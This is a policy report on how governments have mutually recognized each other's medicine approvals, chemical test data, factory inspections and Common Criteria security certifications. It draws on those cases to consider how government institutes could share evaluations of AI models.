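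So the 3.6% figure understates disagreement. But not every failure is a fault in the system. Ebbers and colleagues note that a refusal can mean the procedure kept a poor product away from patients.

### Different standards or distrust

The failure of the early procedures has two common explanations. One is that the countries had different standards, so a medicine that passed in one could reasonably fail in another. The other is that the agencies did not trust each other to apply even shared standards properly.

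Different written rules cannot be the main reason for the objections, because the detailed requirements for trials arrived with the first recognition procedure in 1975 and objections remained universal for years afterwards. But agencies can read the same rules differently, and national habits seem to have mattered. In the 2000 sample, only 10% of withdrawals involved new active substances. Agencies argued mostly about older products, on which each already had a position. If they had mainly doubted each other's competence, one would expect them to worry most about new drugs, where a mistake is most dangerous.

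In later data, however, Ebbers and colleagues found that countries referred 10.5% of applications with a full set of original data, compared with 3.1% of those for generics. But by then many of the most innovative medicines had to use the centralized procedure, so the full applications that remained were an unusual group.

Distrust is harder to test because the main evidence for it is the objections it is supposed to explain. Distrust is important in both Feick's account and the legal history, and the fall in referrals after 2006 fits the idea that agencies came to trust each other by working together. Ebbers and colleagues attribute the fall to learning on both sides, helped by guidance on what counts as a serious risk. Companies had also learned to submit better applications, and perhaps to avoid the countries most likely to object.

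Both explanations give too little weight to the procedure itself. Before 1995, an agency could object with almost no consequences, and nobody could overrule it. The timing of the reference country's approval matters too. Countries referred 8.6% of mutual recognition cases, in which the reference country had already approved the medicine, but only 1.8% of decentralized ones. Part of that gap arises because mutual recognition was more common in the early years, when all referrals were more frequent. Ebbers and colleagues could not adjust for this, but they suggest that a reference country is reluctant to change terms it has already approved.

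The move to the decentralized procedure cannot explain the whole decline either. From 2010 to 2013, countries referred 1.1% of all cases, which is below even the 1.8% average for decentralized procedures over the full period. Most likely, national habits started many of the disputes and distrust prolonged them, while the weak early rules did not require anyone to resolve them. This is an argument for letting other governments' institutes comment on an AI evaluation's test plan and draft report before the first institute publishes its verdict.

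### Competition for reference work

In both national procedures, the company chooses the reference country. *Industry Experience With New EU Procedures* (The Pharma Letter, 1997) reports an early survey in which 17 companies considered only four countries for the role, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. Agencies gain fees and influence from reference work, so they have a reason to compete for it.

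Feick credits competition between agencies, along with legal deadlines, with shortening approval times, especially in the centralized procedure. But an agency could also attract companies by being lenient. Some patient and consumer advocates already thought the whole system favoured industry, and complained that outsiders couldn't check regulators' reasoning because too much of it was kept secret.

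The main reply is that a lenient agency cannot approve a medicine for everyone by itself. Other countries read its assessment and can force a referral. A company also gains little from an easy first review if the approval then fails elsewhere. Feick found little evidence that European procedures had weakened health protection, but conceded that nobody could answer the question precisely. The absence of a second thalidomide, which some observers pointed out, is weak evidence because disasters on that scale are rare under any system.

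Referral outcomes differed widely between reference countries. Of the 54 referred cases led by Denmark, 29 ended without an authorization, compared with 4 of 81 for the Netherlands and none of 37 for Sweden. Agencies handle different kinds of medicine, and these counts leave out every undisputed application, so it would be unfair to conclude that Denmark was lenient. If some Danish assessments were too generous, other agencies caught them by objecting.

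But this safeguard works only if other agencies check the reference country's work, which takes some of the effort that recognition was supposed to save. The same problem would arise if an AI developer could choose which government institute tested its model on behalf of all the others. The centralized procedure reduces this problem by having the EMA's committee, not the company, choose the rapporteurs.

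## Foreign test data and inspections: the OECD system and the 1998 EU–US agreement

Under the EU's medicine procedures, countries had to accept another agency's approval, and they kept checking its work because the result bound them too. Governments can also agree to accept only foreign evidence, such as a laboratory study or an inspector's report, and still decide on approval themselves. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, have done this with chemical safety studies since 1981. The EU and the United States tried it with product tests and factory inspections in a 1998 agreement, which worked for some products and failed for others.

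### Chemical safety studies

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, it has to carry out a long series of laboratory studies to show regulators what the substance does to people, animals and the environment. If every country required its own test methods, the company would have to repeat much of this work for each market.

The OECD created the Mutual Acceptance of Data system to prevent this. Under its decision of 12 May 1981, a study from one member country "shall be accepted in other Member countries" if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (OECD 1981). Such decisions bind every member that does not abstain (OECD, *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*). A regulator therefore cannot reject a qualifying study just because it comes from abroad.

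The Test Guidelines cover the design of a study, including what to measure. For a 90-day feeding study in rodents, for example, they call for a control group and at least three dose levels, with at least ten males and ten females in each group. The OECD keeps revising the guidelines as the science advances.

Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory runs and records a study. Someone must approve a written plan before work starts, and one named person is responsible for the whole study. Staff who do not work on the study check it, and the laboratory archives the raw data so that an outsider can reconstruct the study. The OECD based these principles on rules that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 1976, after its inspectors had found careless and fabricated studies at testing laboratories.

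In 1989, the OECD told its members to set up monitoring bodies that check whether laboratories follow the rules by inspecting them and auditing individual studies. According to the Government of Canada, members have to accept data only if it comes from a country with such a body. Inspectors from other countries periodically visit each monitoring body and watch it carry out an inspection. A Canadian regulator reviewing a Japanese study does not have to visit the Japanese laboratory, because it can rely on Japanese inspectors whose work foreign inspectors have observed.

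Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa were full participants by the time the OECD last estimated its savings.

### Same study, different conclusions

A regulator that has to accept a study can still disagree about what it means. Suppose a laboratory feeds rats a new weedkiller at daily doses of 10, 50 and 250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Nothing happens at 10. At 50, the rats' livers are slightly enlarged but otherwise healthy, and at 250 they are damaged.

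Country A counts the enlargement as harm, so it takes 10 as the highest dose without a harmful effect. Country B considers the enlargement a harmless adaptation and takes 50. Both divide their figure by the customary safety factor of 100, which allows for differences between rats and people and between one person and another. Although both accepted the study in full, A gets a safe daily intake of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram and B gets 0.5, five times as much.

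Countries can also agree on the science but apply different limits. The EU allows no more than 0.1 micrograms of any single pesticide per litre of groundwater, regardless of its toxicity. In 2004, it refused to keep approving the weedkiller atrazine because the evidence did not show that atrazine would stay below that limit. The United States allows 3 micrograms of atrazine per litre of drinking water and kept the product on the market. Well water with 1 microgram of atrazine per litre would meet the US limit but exceed the EU's, even if both regulators accepted the measurement.

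Governments also choose which studies to demand. A separate 1982 OECD decision calls only for enough information for a "meaningful assessment" of a new chemical's hazards before it goes on sale.

A study can meet both of the OECD's conditions and still be bad at detecting harm. This problem was part of a late-2000s dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings. Regulators in the United States and Europe relied heavily on a few large industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice. Academic researchers, who had reported effects at much lower doses, complained that regulators gave their work little weight because it did not follow those rules. They also objected that one of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates.

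The critics were right that Good Laboratory Practice does not make a study relevant or sensitive. But many of the academic studies used few animals, and regulators often could not check the raw data. Good records let a regulator trust a study's numbers. The regulator still has to judge whether the study could have detected the effect of concern.

AI evaluations need the same two checks. An institute could keep perfect logs of a hacking test and still miss most of what the model can do because it set the token cap too low.

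### What the OECD system saves

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) puts net savings from the OECD's chemical safety work at more than €309 million a year. The OECD's *Sectoral studies* calls this a rare calculation of both the benefits and the costs of regulatory cooperation.

| Source | € million per year |
|---|---|
| No repeat tests of new pesticides | 206.9 |
| No repeat tests of biocides, such as disinfectants | 61.3 |
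| Fewer tests of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| No repeat tests of existing chemicals | 0.8 |
| Pesticide review reports in a common format | 2.2 |
| Pesticide applications in a common format | 2.0 |
| Cost of the programme | −8.4 |
| Net savings | 309.5 |

Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the total. The OECD counted 11 new pesticides a year and used manufacturers' average testing cost of €21.5 million each, so testing them all once costs €236.5 million. It assumed that each pesticide goes on sale in 3.5 regions, so 2.5 regions receive foreign data. It estimated from a 2018 survey of companies that, without common rules, a region would reject 35% of this data and make the company test again. The repeat tests would cost 236.5 × 2.5 × 0.35, or €206.9 million a year.

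The assumed 35% rejection rate is the weakest number. Nobody can observe how much data countries would reject without the system, and the estimate comes from companies that benefit from the system. With a rejection rate of 10%, the saving on pesticides would be only €59 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative, because countries are unlikely to accept 65% of data from methods that differ from their own.

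The cost figures also look incomplete, since they cover OECD staff and the time and travel of national delegates but apparently not the inspectors who monitor laboratories. Still, by the OECD's figures, the programme would pay for itself even if regions rejected only 1.5% of pesticide data, so the case for it does not depend on the exact rejection rate.

An earlier estimate, based on 2006–2008 data, was €177 million. The newer estimate is higher partly because it includes biocides, which the OECD had left out before. By the newer estimate, the programme also spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. Roughly 30% of those animals are spared by methods that predict a chemical's effects from its structure or from data on similar chemicals.

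Nearly all the savings come from not repeating tests. Less than 1% comes from review reports that other governments can use more easily. This helps to explain why joint clinical assessments can save less money. They can save only the cost of reviewing trials, which is a few hundred thousand euros per medicine on the European Commission's figures, whereas the OECD's method implies a saving of almost €19 million per pesticide.

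### One treaty with six annexes

The 1998 EU–US agreement began as trade policy. While the EU was removing barriers between its own members, American companies worried about being at a disadvantage in Europe. Business leaders on both sides campaigned for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates of the savings exceeded $1.5 billion (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*).

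In the 1998 agreement, the EU and the United States each let the other's laboratories, certifiers or authorities check products against the importing side's rules. Neither side had to change its own rules or accept the other's. For instance, a Dutch laboratory could test a telephone against limits set by the United States, and the American regulator would accept the certificate.

A company that sold the telephone in both markets might still have to pay for tests under two sets of rules, even if one laboratory did them all. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005) that this can make the efficiency gain a "mirage".

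A common framework set out how to appoint, monitor and suspend the testing bodies. Six annexes applied it to particular products, and each included a transition period in which the regulators were supposed to gain confidence in each other.

| Annex | US regulator | Planned transition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
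| Electromagnetic compatibility | FCC | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | Coast Guard | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | FDA | 3 years | Extended by 2 years, then lapsed in 2003 |
| Inspections of medicine factories | FDA | 3 years | Unused until its revision in 2017 |

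Correia de Brito and colleagues estimate that the working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade the negotiators intended to cover.

### Telecommunications and electrical equipment

The telecommunications annex covered products such as telephones and network equipment. The annex on electromagnetic compatibility covered interference, such as whether a computer disturbs a nearby radio. Both started fairly easily because the industry was already moving towards international standards and its companies wanted quicker access to foreign markets. The FCC, which had certified new telecommunications equipment itself, also began to let private laboratories do so in 1998. By June 2001, the United States had appointed 23 bodies to certify telecommunications equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility.

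Yet the EU soon made much of this unnecessary. In 1998, it relaxed its rules to let manufacturers declare that their telecommunications equipment complied, without an outside certificate. It did the same for electromagnetic compatibility in 2004. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that agreements of this kind are easiest for lightly regulated products, where companies need them least.

The annex on recreational craft failed for a different reason. It covered safety, but the EU later added rules on noise and exhaust emissions to the same law, and nobody extended the annex to cover them. American boatbuilders had hardly used it anyway, because they already had arrangements with European certifiers who knew their products. An agreement on AI evaluations could go out of date in the same way if it listed particular risks and governments then began testing for others.

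The electrical safety annex was a worse failure. The EU let manufacturers of ordinary electrical goods declare their own compliance, so American exporters gained almost nothing from the annex. European exporters needed approval from a laboratory recognized by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. OSHA's acceptance of European laboratories would have helped these exporters but exposed American laboratories to new competition. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found no American group that pressed for the annex to take effect, and the US electrical manufacturers' association had at first opposed it.

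The annex stated that OSHA would rely on European authorities to inspect European laboratories. OSHA insisted on its own visits anyway, and in October 2000 it began charging for its reviews. It also rejected some applications because they were incomplete or in the wrong language.

OSHA had some reason to be annoyed. Applications came from 15 countries, mostly in languages other than English, and the EU had passed them on without much review. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a functioning joint committee could have solved these problems, which seems right, since translation is not technically difficult. But OSHA would have had to do extra work for a result that no American constituency wanted. It also remained responsible for the safety of American workers if a European laboratory made a mistake.

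### Medical devices

The negotiators were cautious about medical devices. The annex covered the lowest-risk products, such as bandages, and a list of medium-risk ones, which the FDA could extend after a pilot programme. It excluded the riskiest devices.

The medical device annex still failed. The two sides classified devices differently, and the EU let manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance, while the FDA wanted to keep control of even these products. The regulators never completed the joint exercises meant to build confidence, even with two extra years. The EU later said that other cooperation with the FDA had superseded the annex.

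The FDA was willing to use outside reviewers. In 1998, it started a programme that let private bodies review most kinds of medical device, and it now takes part in the Medical Device Single Audit Program. It could choose the reviewers in its own programme, but the annex would have required it to accept bodies that European governments had chosen.

### Inspections of medicine factories

Regulators regularly inspect drug factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, the rules for keeping medicines pure and at the right strength. Without an agreement, American and European inspectors may visit the same factory and ask for the same records.

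The 1998 annex was supposed to end this duplication within three years, once each side had found the other's regulatory system equivalent. The two sides did not agree on a definition of good manufacturing practice, so the annex contained both versions. The FDA decided it had to study the EU's laws and each member state's laws, institutions and practices. It also wanted joint training and inspections, and complained that it had received too little money for the work.

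The EU was also partly at fault. According to press reports at the time, US experts suspected that the European Commission was ambivalent because a close examination might show that EU countries inspected factories inconsistently. But Canada, which had a similar agreement with the EU, evaluated the same 15 countries in less time than the United States had allowed itself, so the task was feasible for a regulator that gave it priority.

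Work resumed in 2014, after a 2012 US law had authorized the FDA to rely on inspections by foreign authorities that it found capable of meeting American requirements. The two sides adopted a new version of the annex, which appears in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017).

The new version lets the FDA assess whether an authority is "capable" and doesn't require the authority's procedures to be identical to the FDA's. It also set a timetable for each country. Recognition would start on 1 November 2017, provided the FDA had approved at least eight authorities or had not received complete files from enough authorities. The remaining countries could join later, so a slow or weak inspectorate no longer delayed the others.

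The FDA still assessed every country separately. EU law leaves national authorities some discretion in applying the common rules, so the FDA concluded that it could not judge them all at once. Its investigators accompanied each national inspectorate on an inspection of a medicine factory to check whether the inspectorate had the skills, staff and procedures to do the job, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*. The EU assessed the FDA in turn, with a team led by the British medicines regulator, and approved it in June 2017.

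The first eight countries whose inspectorates the FDA recognized were Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It had not recognized any foreign inspectorate before, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*. On 11 July 2019, Slovakia became the last of the 28 countries to be recognized, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. The assessments had taken the FDA five years, and 21 years had passed since the original agreement.

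Under the annex, the importing side still accepts only the "factual findings" in an inspection document. If Italian inspectors report mould near a filling line, the FDA accepts that the mould was there but decides for itself whether to block the product. It can also refuse a report on specific grounds, such as inconsistencies in it or defects in medicines already on sale, but it must explain why. It may still inspect the factory itself, though both sides agreed that this should be an exception.

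The duty to accept reports applies only to factories in the inspectors' own territory. If French inspectors visit a factory in India, the FDA may use their report but does not have to. The annex also excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, and it postponed a decision on vaccines and plasma-derived medicines.

Each side must keep auditing its own inspectorates and may invite the other to take part. The FDA can suspend an authority that falls below the standard, but normally still accepts that authority's earlier reports.

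### Why some annexes worked

Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this kind of arrangement "managed mutual recognition" because governments attach conditions to what they accept. Negotiators can adjust how similar the two systems must be at the start, how automatic recognition is, which products it covers, and what checks remain afterwards. For example, a cautious government can begin with a few low-risk products and add more as it gains experience.

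All six annexes had a joint committee and procedures for suspending recognition, so the checks that remained afterwards do not explain why some annexes worked and others failed. Limited coverage was not enough to make an annex work either, since the annex on medical devices began with bandages and still failed.

Similar rules at the start are a better predictor of success. The telecommunications annex, which worked, relied increasingly on international standards. In 2004, the EU and the United States easily concluded a separate agreement on 49 types of marine equipment because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. That year, the European Commission decided that further agreements were not worth negotiating without common or closely aligned rules.

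American and European inspectors now rely on each other's factory inspections without following identical procedures, which suggests that the Commission overstated its case. Correia de Brito and colleagues, writing a year before the annex was revised, also treated medicines as a field that needed considerable alignment first. It helped that the inspectors had to accept only facts, which is easier than accepting a verdict another authority reached under different rules.

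The regulator's own interest in the arrangement fits the outcomes at least as well. The FCC was handing work to private laboratories anyway, whereas OSHA stood to gain only more work. The FDA had more to gain from the revised inspection annex, because inspectors who no longer had to visit European factories could go to riskier ones elsewhere. The FDA already had this motive in 2001, when one of its officials told Nicolaidis and Shaffer that fewer tests in Europe would free resources to check products such as surgical gloves from Malaysia. The 2012 law and the easier standard of capability probably allowed the FDA to act on it.

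Inferring that a regulator was willing from the fact that its annex worked would be circular. Nicolaidis and Shaffer warn of the same problem in judging whether two systems are compatible. The FCC's reform and the 2012 law are better evidence of willingness, since both came before the annexes took effect. But six annexes are too few to separate the regulator's interest from other causes, and the FDA's programme for private device reviewers shows that a domestic reform does not guarantee success abroad.

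The Congressional Research Service's *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* identifies regulators' domestic focus as a key obstacle and says high-level political support is often proposed as a remedy. The 1998 agreement had the support of presidents and chief executives, but that did not sway OSHA or the FDA. An agreement on AI evaluations could meet the same resistance, even with leaders' support, if the institutes that must rely on foreign tests expect only extra work and blame from it.

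The FDA spent five years assessing inspectorates, and once it has found one capable, it can use that inspectorate's reports on factories and medicines that did not exist during the assessment. Five years would be far too long to assess an individual AI model, but governments could likewise assess each other's testing institutes. They could send observers to watch an institute test a model, then rely on that institute for later models as long as its staff and methods remain good enough.

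## Common Criteria: mutual recognition of computer security evaluations

The Common Criteria is probably the closest existing precedent for shared AI testing. Under this international standard, governments have recognized each other's security evaluations of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards since 2000. They have done so even though security evaluation involves more than checking against known rules, which is mostly what factory inspectors do. Evaluators also have to look for weaknesses nobody has found yet, in a product its maker keeps changing. Some of their methods are secret, and governments may have their own reasons for not disclosing a weakness.

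### Security targets, profiles and levels

Every evaluation is based on a security target, a document in which the company states which parts of the product it wants examined and how those parts protect the user. Evaluators examine only what this document covers. In *SoK*, a study of failed evaluations, former evaluator Patel (2026) warns that a product can therefore be certified even if nobody looked at its most-used features.

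A protection profile limits this freedom by setting shared requirements for one type of product. A profile for firewalls might require encrypted connections for administrators and a log of failed logins. Like a PICO in a joint clinical assessment, the profile defines what will be assessed before testing begins.

The standard also has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which describe how thoroughly the evaluators examine a product. The usual requirements, in simplified form, are these:

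| Level | What the evaluators examine | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product and its manuals | Basic |
| EAL2 | Also the outline of the design and the developer's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Also how the developer protects and controls its work | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also the detailed design and some of the source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Also a more rigorous description of the design | Moderate |
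| EAL6 and EAL7 | Also mathematical models and, at EAL7, proofs about the design | High |

A "basic" attacker has standard equipment, publicly available knowledge and little time. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures the evaluators' effort, so an EAL4 firewall may have fewer security features than an EAL2 one.

Countries use the levels differently. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), European protection profiles let customers choose a level to suit their needs, while American ones fix a minimum set of requirements and allow no choice. The American scheme has since abandoned the levels and requires a product to match its profile exactly, with nothing added or left out.

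### A firewall from Canada to New Zealand

Suppose a Canadian company wants to sell a firewall to government agencies in Canada and New Zealand. It writes a security target that follows the international profile for such devices and hires a private laboratory that the Canadian authorities have licensed.

The evaluators set up the firewall using only the company's instructions. They then test each function in the security target. If the company claims that the firewall supports twelve encryption methods, the evaluators try all twelve and may find that it accepts only nine. They also present invalid credentials to see whether the firewall rejects them for the right reason. When a claim proves false, the company has to change either the product or the security target.

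The evaluators also search public sources for known weaknesses in the firewall and try to exploit them. In evaluations based on a profile, they usually act as the basic attacker. The laboratory sends its full technical report to Canada's certification body, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. The public can read the security target and a shorter certification report, but the technical report remains confidential.

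New Zealand does not issue Common Criteria certificates. Its agencies can accept a Canadian finding that a firewall meets its security target, without testing it again. They still decide whether to buy the firewall, and may reject it if it lacks a function they need.

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has an exception for national security. If a New Zealand agency wants to use a certified firewall to protect classified information, New Zealand may refuse to recognize the certificate "in respect of that application only", according to an earlier text of the arrangement. It would still have to recognize the certificate for an ordinary payroll network. The exception is narrow for firewalls, but the same wording in an AI agreement could exempt much of what the agreement covers, since some of the most important AI tests concern cyberattacks and weapons.

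The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Many of them, known as certificate-consuming members, recognize certificates but issue none. The arrangement had 18 issuing members in March 2023. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because British developers and customers showed little demand for them and its cybersecurity agency thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, stopped in 2021. Both countries still recognize other members' certificates.

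### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

The arrangement originally covered certificates up to EAL4. Since September 2014, members have had to recognize a new certificate in full only if the evaluation followed a collaborative protection profile, which governments, companies and laboratories from several countries write together. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that members have to recognize other new certificates only up to EAL2, plus any requirements on how the company fixes flaws. If the Canadian company had its firewall evaluated at EAL4 without such a profile, New Zealand would have to recognize only the part of the work that EAL2 requires.

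All the members supported collaborative profiles when they discussed the reform in September 2012. According to the CCRA committee's vision statement, they expected the profiles to produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". This suggests that they doubted whether existing results were comparable. Two unnamed countries objected to the EAL2 limit.

A profile can tell evaluators exactly how to test an encryption method, but nobody can write step-by-step instructions for finding an unknown flaw. Patel explains that the depth of this search depends on the evaluator's skill and curiosity, and on the time left. Two laboratories could therefore both award EAL4 after very different amounts of effort. The company seeking certification also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives laboratories a reason not to search too hard. A foreign government cannot easily check how thorough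 the search was, because it does not normally see the full technical report.

The 2014 reform made Common Criteria certificates more comparable, but a company that wanted a deeper evaluation could no longer count on other member countries to recognize it. AI evaluators face the same problem with elicitation. Governments would probably find it easier to recognize a fixed set of test questions than several weeks of expert red-teaming, even if the red-teaming revealed more.

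### The smaller European group and the EUCC

A group of European countries continued to recognize higher levels under a separate agreement, SOG-IS. According to Viou (2026), recognition typically went up to EAL4 for ordinary products. It went higher only in particular technical domains, such as smart cards and devices with a protective casing. An annex to the agreement sets out these domains (SOG-IS, 2010).

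The domains made trust easier because they were narrow. For smart cards, the Europeans developed common documents that specify what a laboratory must be able to do and how to rate the difficulty of an attack. Evaluators still had to use judgment, but they used it on similar products and rated attacks on the same scale. European countries also had a commercial motive, since several large makers of smart-card chips, including Infineon and NXP, are European.

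The EU has replaced the SOG-IS agreement with a law that sets up an EU Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025. Six weeks later, the French cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates. Thales' *Introducing EUCC* reports that one was for the company's tachograph card, which works with the device that records a truck driver's hours. National schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*.

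*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) defines two levels for the scheme. "Substantial" corresponds roughly to EAL1 to EAL3, and "high" to EAL4 and above. All EU countries recognize both. A product evaluated against the strongest attackers (roughly EAL5 and above) normally has to belong to one of two technical domains, smart cards or devices with protective casings, or to a category with an approved profile. The EU has therefore kept the old limits on the most demanding evaluations even though recognition is now compulsory.

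Certification bodies that issue "high" certificates must also be reviewed by their peers at least every five years. At least two experts from certification bodies in different countries visit the body and examine at least two of its evaluations at this level. For work in a technical domain, they also visit the laboratory and interview its evaluators, which lets them judge skills that a certificate cannot show.

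The EU recognizes certificates from a country outside the EU under the scheme only if the two have a separate agreement. For "high" certificates, that agreement must include an equivalent of the peer reviews. Patel considers it an open question whether the American and European approaches will converge or split into regional systems. The EU's rules may also change, because the European Commission proposed a replacement for the underlying Cybersecurity Act in January 2026.

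### When the company patches the product

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Suppose version 5.1 of the Canadian firewall turns out to have a serious flaw, and the company fixes it in version 5.2. The agency in New Zealand can keep using the certified version despite the flaw, or install the safer version without a certificate.

Certification bodies have a procedure to reduce this problem. The company describes the change, and the certification body decides whether it is minor or major. A minor change needs only a short maintenance report. A major one requires a new evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply.

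This procedure helps least with urgent security patches. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives a change "to resolve an exploitable vulnerability" as an example of a major change. This classification makes sense because a hasty fix can introduce new flaws, but it makes a version with a security fix harder to certify than one that only corrects a spelling mistake.

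The EUCC offers companies a way around this if the laboratory assesses their patching process during the original evaluation. If a company later finds a vulnerability with critical effects, it may release a patch immediately while the laboratory evaluates the patch, but it must send the patch to the laboratory within five working days. Major changes to fix less serious vulnerabilities still have to go through the ordinary review.

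An agreement on AI evaluations could use the same idea. Governments could agree in advance which changes to a model or its safeguards require new testing, and let the developer release an urgent fix while an institute repeats the relevant tests.

Certificates also become outdated when the product stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. Under the international arrangement, certificates move to an archive after five years unless the certification body extends them. EUCC certificates also normally last no more than five years. National authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of them each year, and a certification body must withdraw a certificate if a significant vulnerability cannot be fixed.

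The older maintenance procedure had a mixed record. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 maintenance updates for products in which a vulnerability had become public after certification. One update came three years after certification and fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Several companies argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons in documents that the public cannot read.

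### Cost and later vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Patel repeats their estimate but does not independently confirm it. At that price, avoiding one repeat evaluation saves far more than avoiding one national review of a medicine's trials, but much less than avoiding a new set of pesticide studies.

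To find out whether certification predicts better security, Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 certified products. They then tested whether more strictly evaluated products had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. The results are correlations from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and a negative number means that stricter evaluation went with better security.

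| Aspect of the evaluation | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

A product's overall evaluation level had practically no relationship with its number of vulnerabilities, but products evaluated at higher levels tended to have less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationships with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings.

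Even this modest relationship may not be an effect of certification. Products at higher levels may be simpler, or their makers may be more careful anyway. More people also look for flaws in popular products. The researchers had to leave out smart cards because that industry rarely reports flaws to the public database, so the results are weak evidence about the products with the most demanding evaluations. They also counted flaws in parts of a product that the evaluators had not agreed to examine, which is unfair to the evaluators but probably matches what buyers care about.

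The best-known failure involved smart cards. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated encryption keys. It allowed attackers to work out secret keys. Some of the chips had been certified as resistant to highly capable attackers. The flaw also affected Estonia's national identity cards.

Information about ROCA was slow to reach the people who needed it. In June 2017, EU countries received a memo that named two affected products. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty software, so the memo was not enough to alert its government. Estonia learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues later used their own software to link 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16, though not every product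 that mentions a vulnerable one contains the faulty part.

Under the EUCC, national authorities must now share information about vulnerabilities in certified products with each other and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The authorities receive enough information to understand a flaw's impact, but certification bodies must leave out how to exploit it. AI institutes will need a similar arrangement, because a government that relied on a foreign test needs to know if someone later discovers a dangerous ability the testers missed.

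### Paperwork or security

Critics have called certification "security theatre". Patel recounts how researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. The evaluators had apparently not considered such a cheap attack. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certification report assumed attackers could never connect a malicious device to its local network. So the evaluators probably never tested the camera's network connection, which is one of the first things an attacker would try.

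These cases support the complaint that a company can earn a certificate by writing a convenient security target instead of making a safer product. Much of the evaluation work is also producing and correcting documents. These documents matter, though, because an administrator who cannot follow the instructions will not reproduce the configuration the laboratory tested.

Defenders can reply that a certificate is meant to confirm that a particular version of a product met the claims in its security target, not that the product has no vulnerabilities. The evaluation does catch false claims and known flaws in third-party software. Patel sorts the common failures into nine classes and thinks companies could prevent seven of them by preparing better. The other two are the limited search for unknown flaws and the ageing of certificates. Patel worked at a single American laboratory between 2019 and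 2021 and does not estimate how often any of these failures happen.

Few buyers will read a certificate as narrowly as the defenders do, although the defenders are right about what it means. After an evaluation, the laboratory knows which functions it tested thoroughly and which it barely tested, but the buyer learns mainly that the product passed. Mutual recognition makes this worse, because a foreign buyer is even further from the laboratory. An AI institute should therefore share the limits of its testing along with the result, under confidentiality rules if necessary.

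The Common Criteria method is also hard to apply to AI. Evaluators can try each encryption method on a list, but nobody can list everything a trained model might do. Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should state. Evaluations take months, so a product that changes every week is out of date before its evaluation ends. One possible answer is to certify the developer's process for building and testing new versions, and to check occasional samples. This would suit AI developers, who update their models often, but governments would be relying on the developer's procedures for most of the versions people use.

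## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes

Since 2024, a network of government AI institutes has tested models together, mostly to find out why their results differ. The institutes are at a much earlier stage than governments were when they recognized each other's computer security certificates. Those governments had already agreed on a common method and on which laboratories to trust.

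The network has published reports on three joint exercises. The models tested are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the reports still show how much an AI test's result can depend on who runs it.

### A network without a treaty

The international network of AI safety institutes goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. Italy and Germany also signed and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, but in September the United States announced that Kenya would take the last place. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

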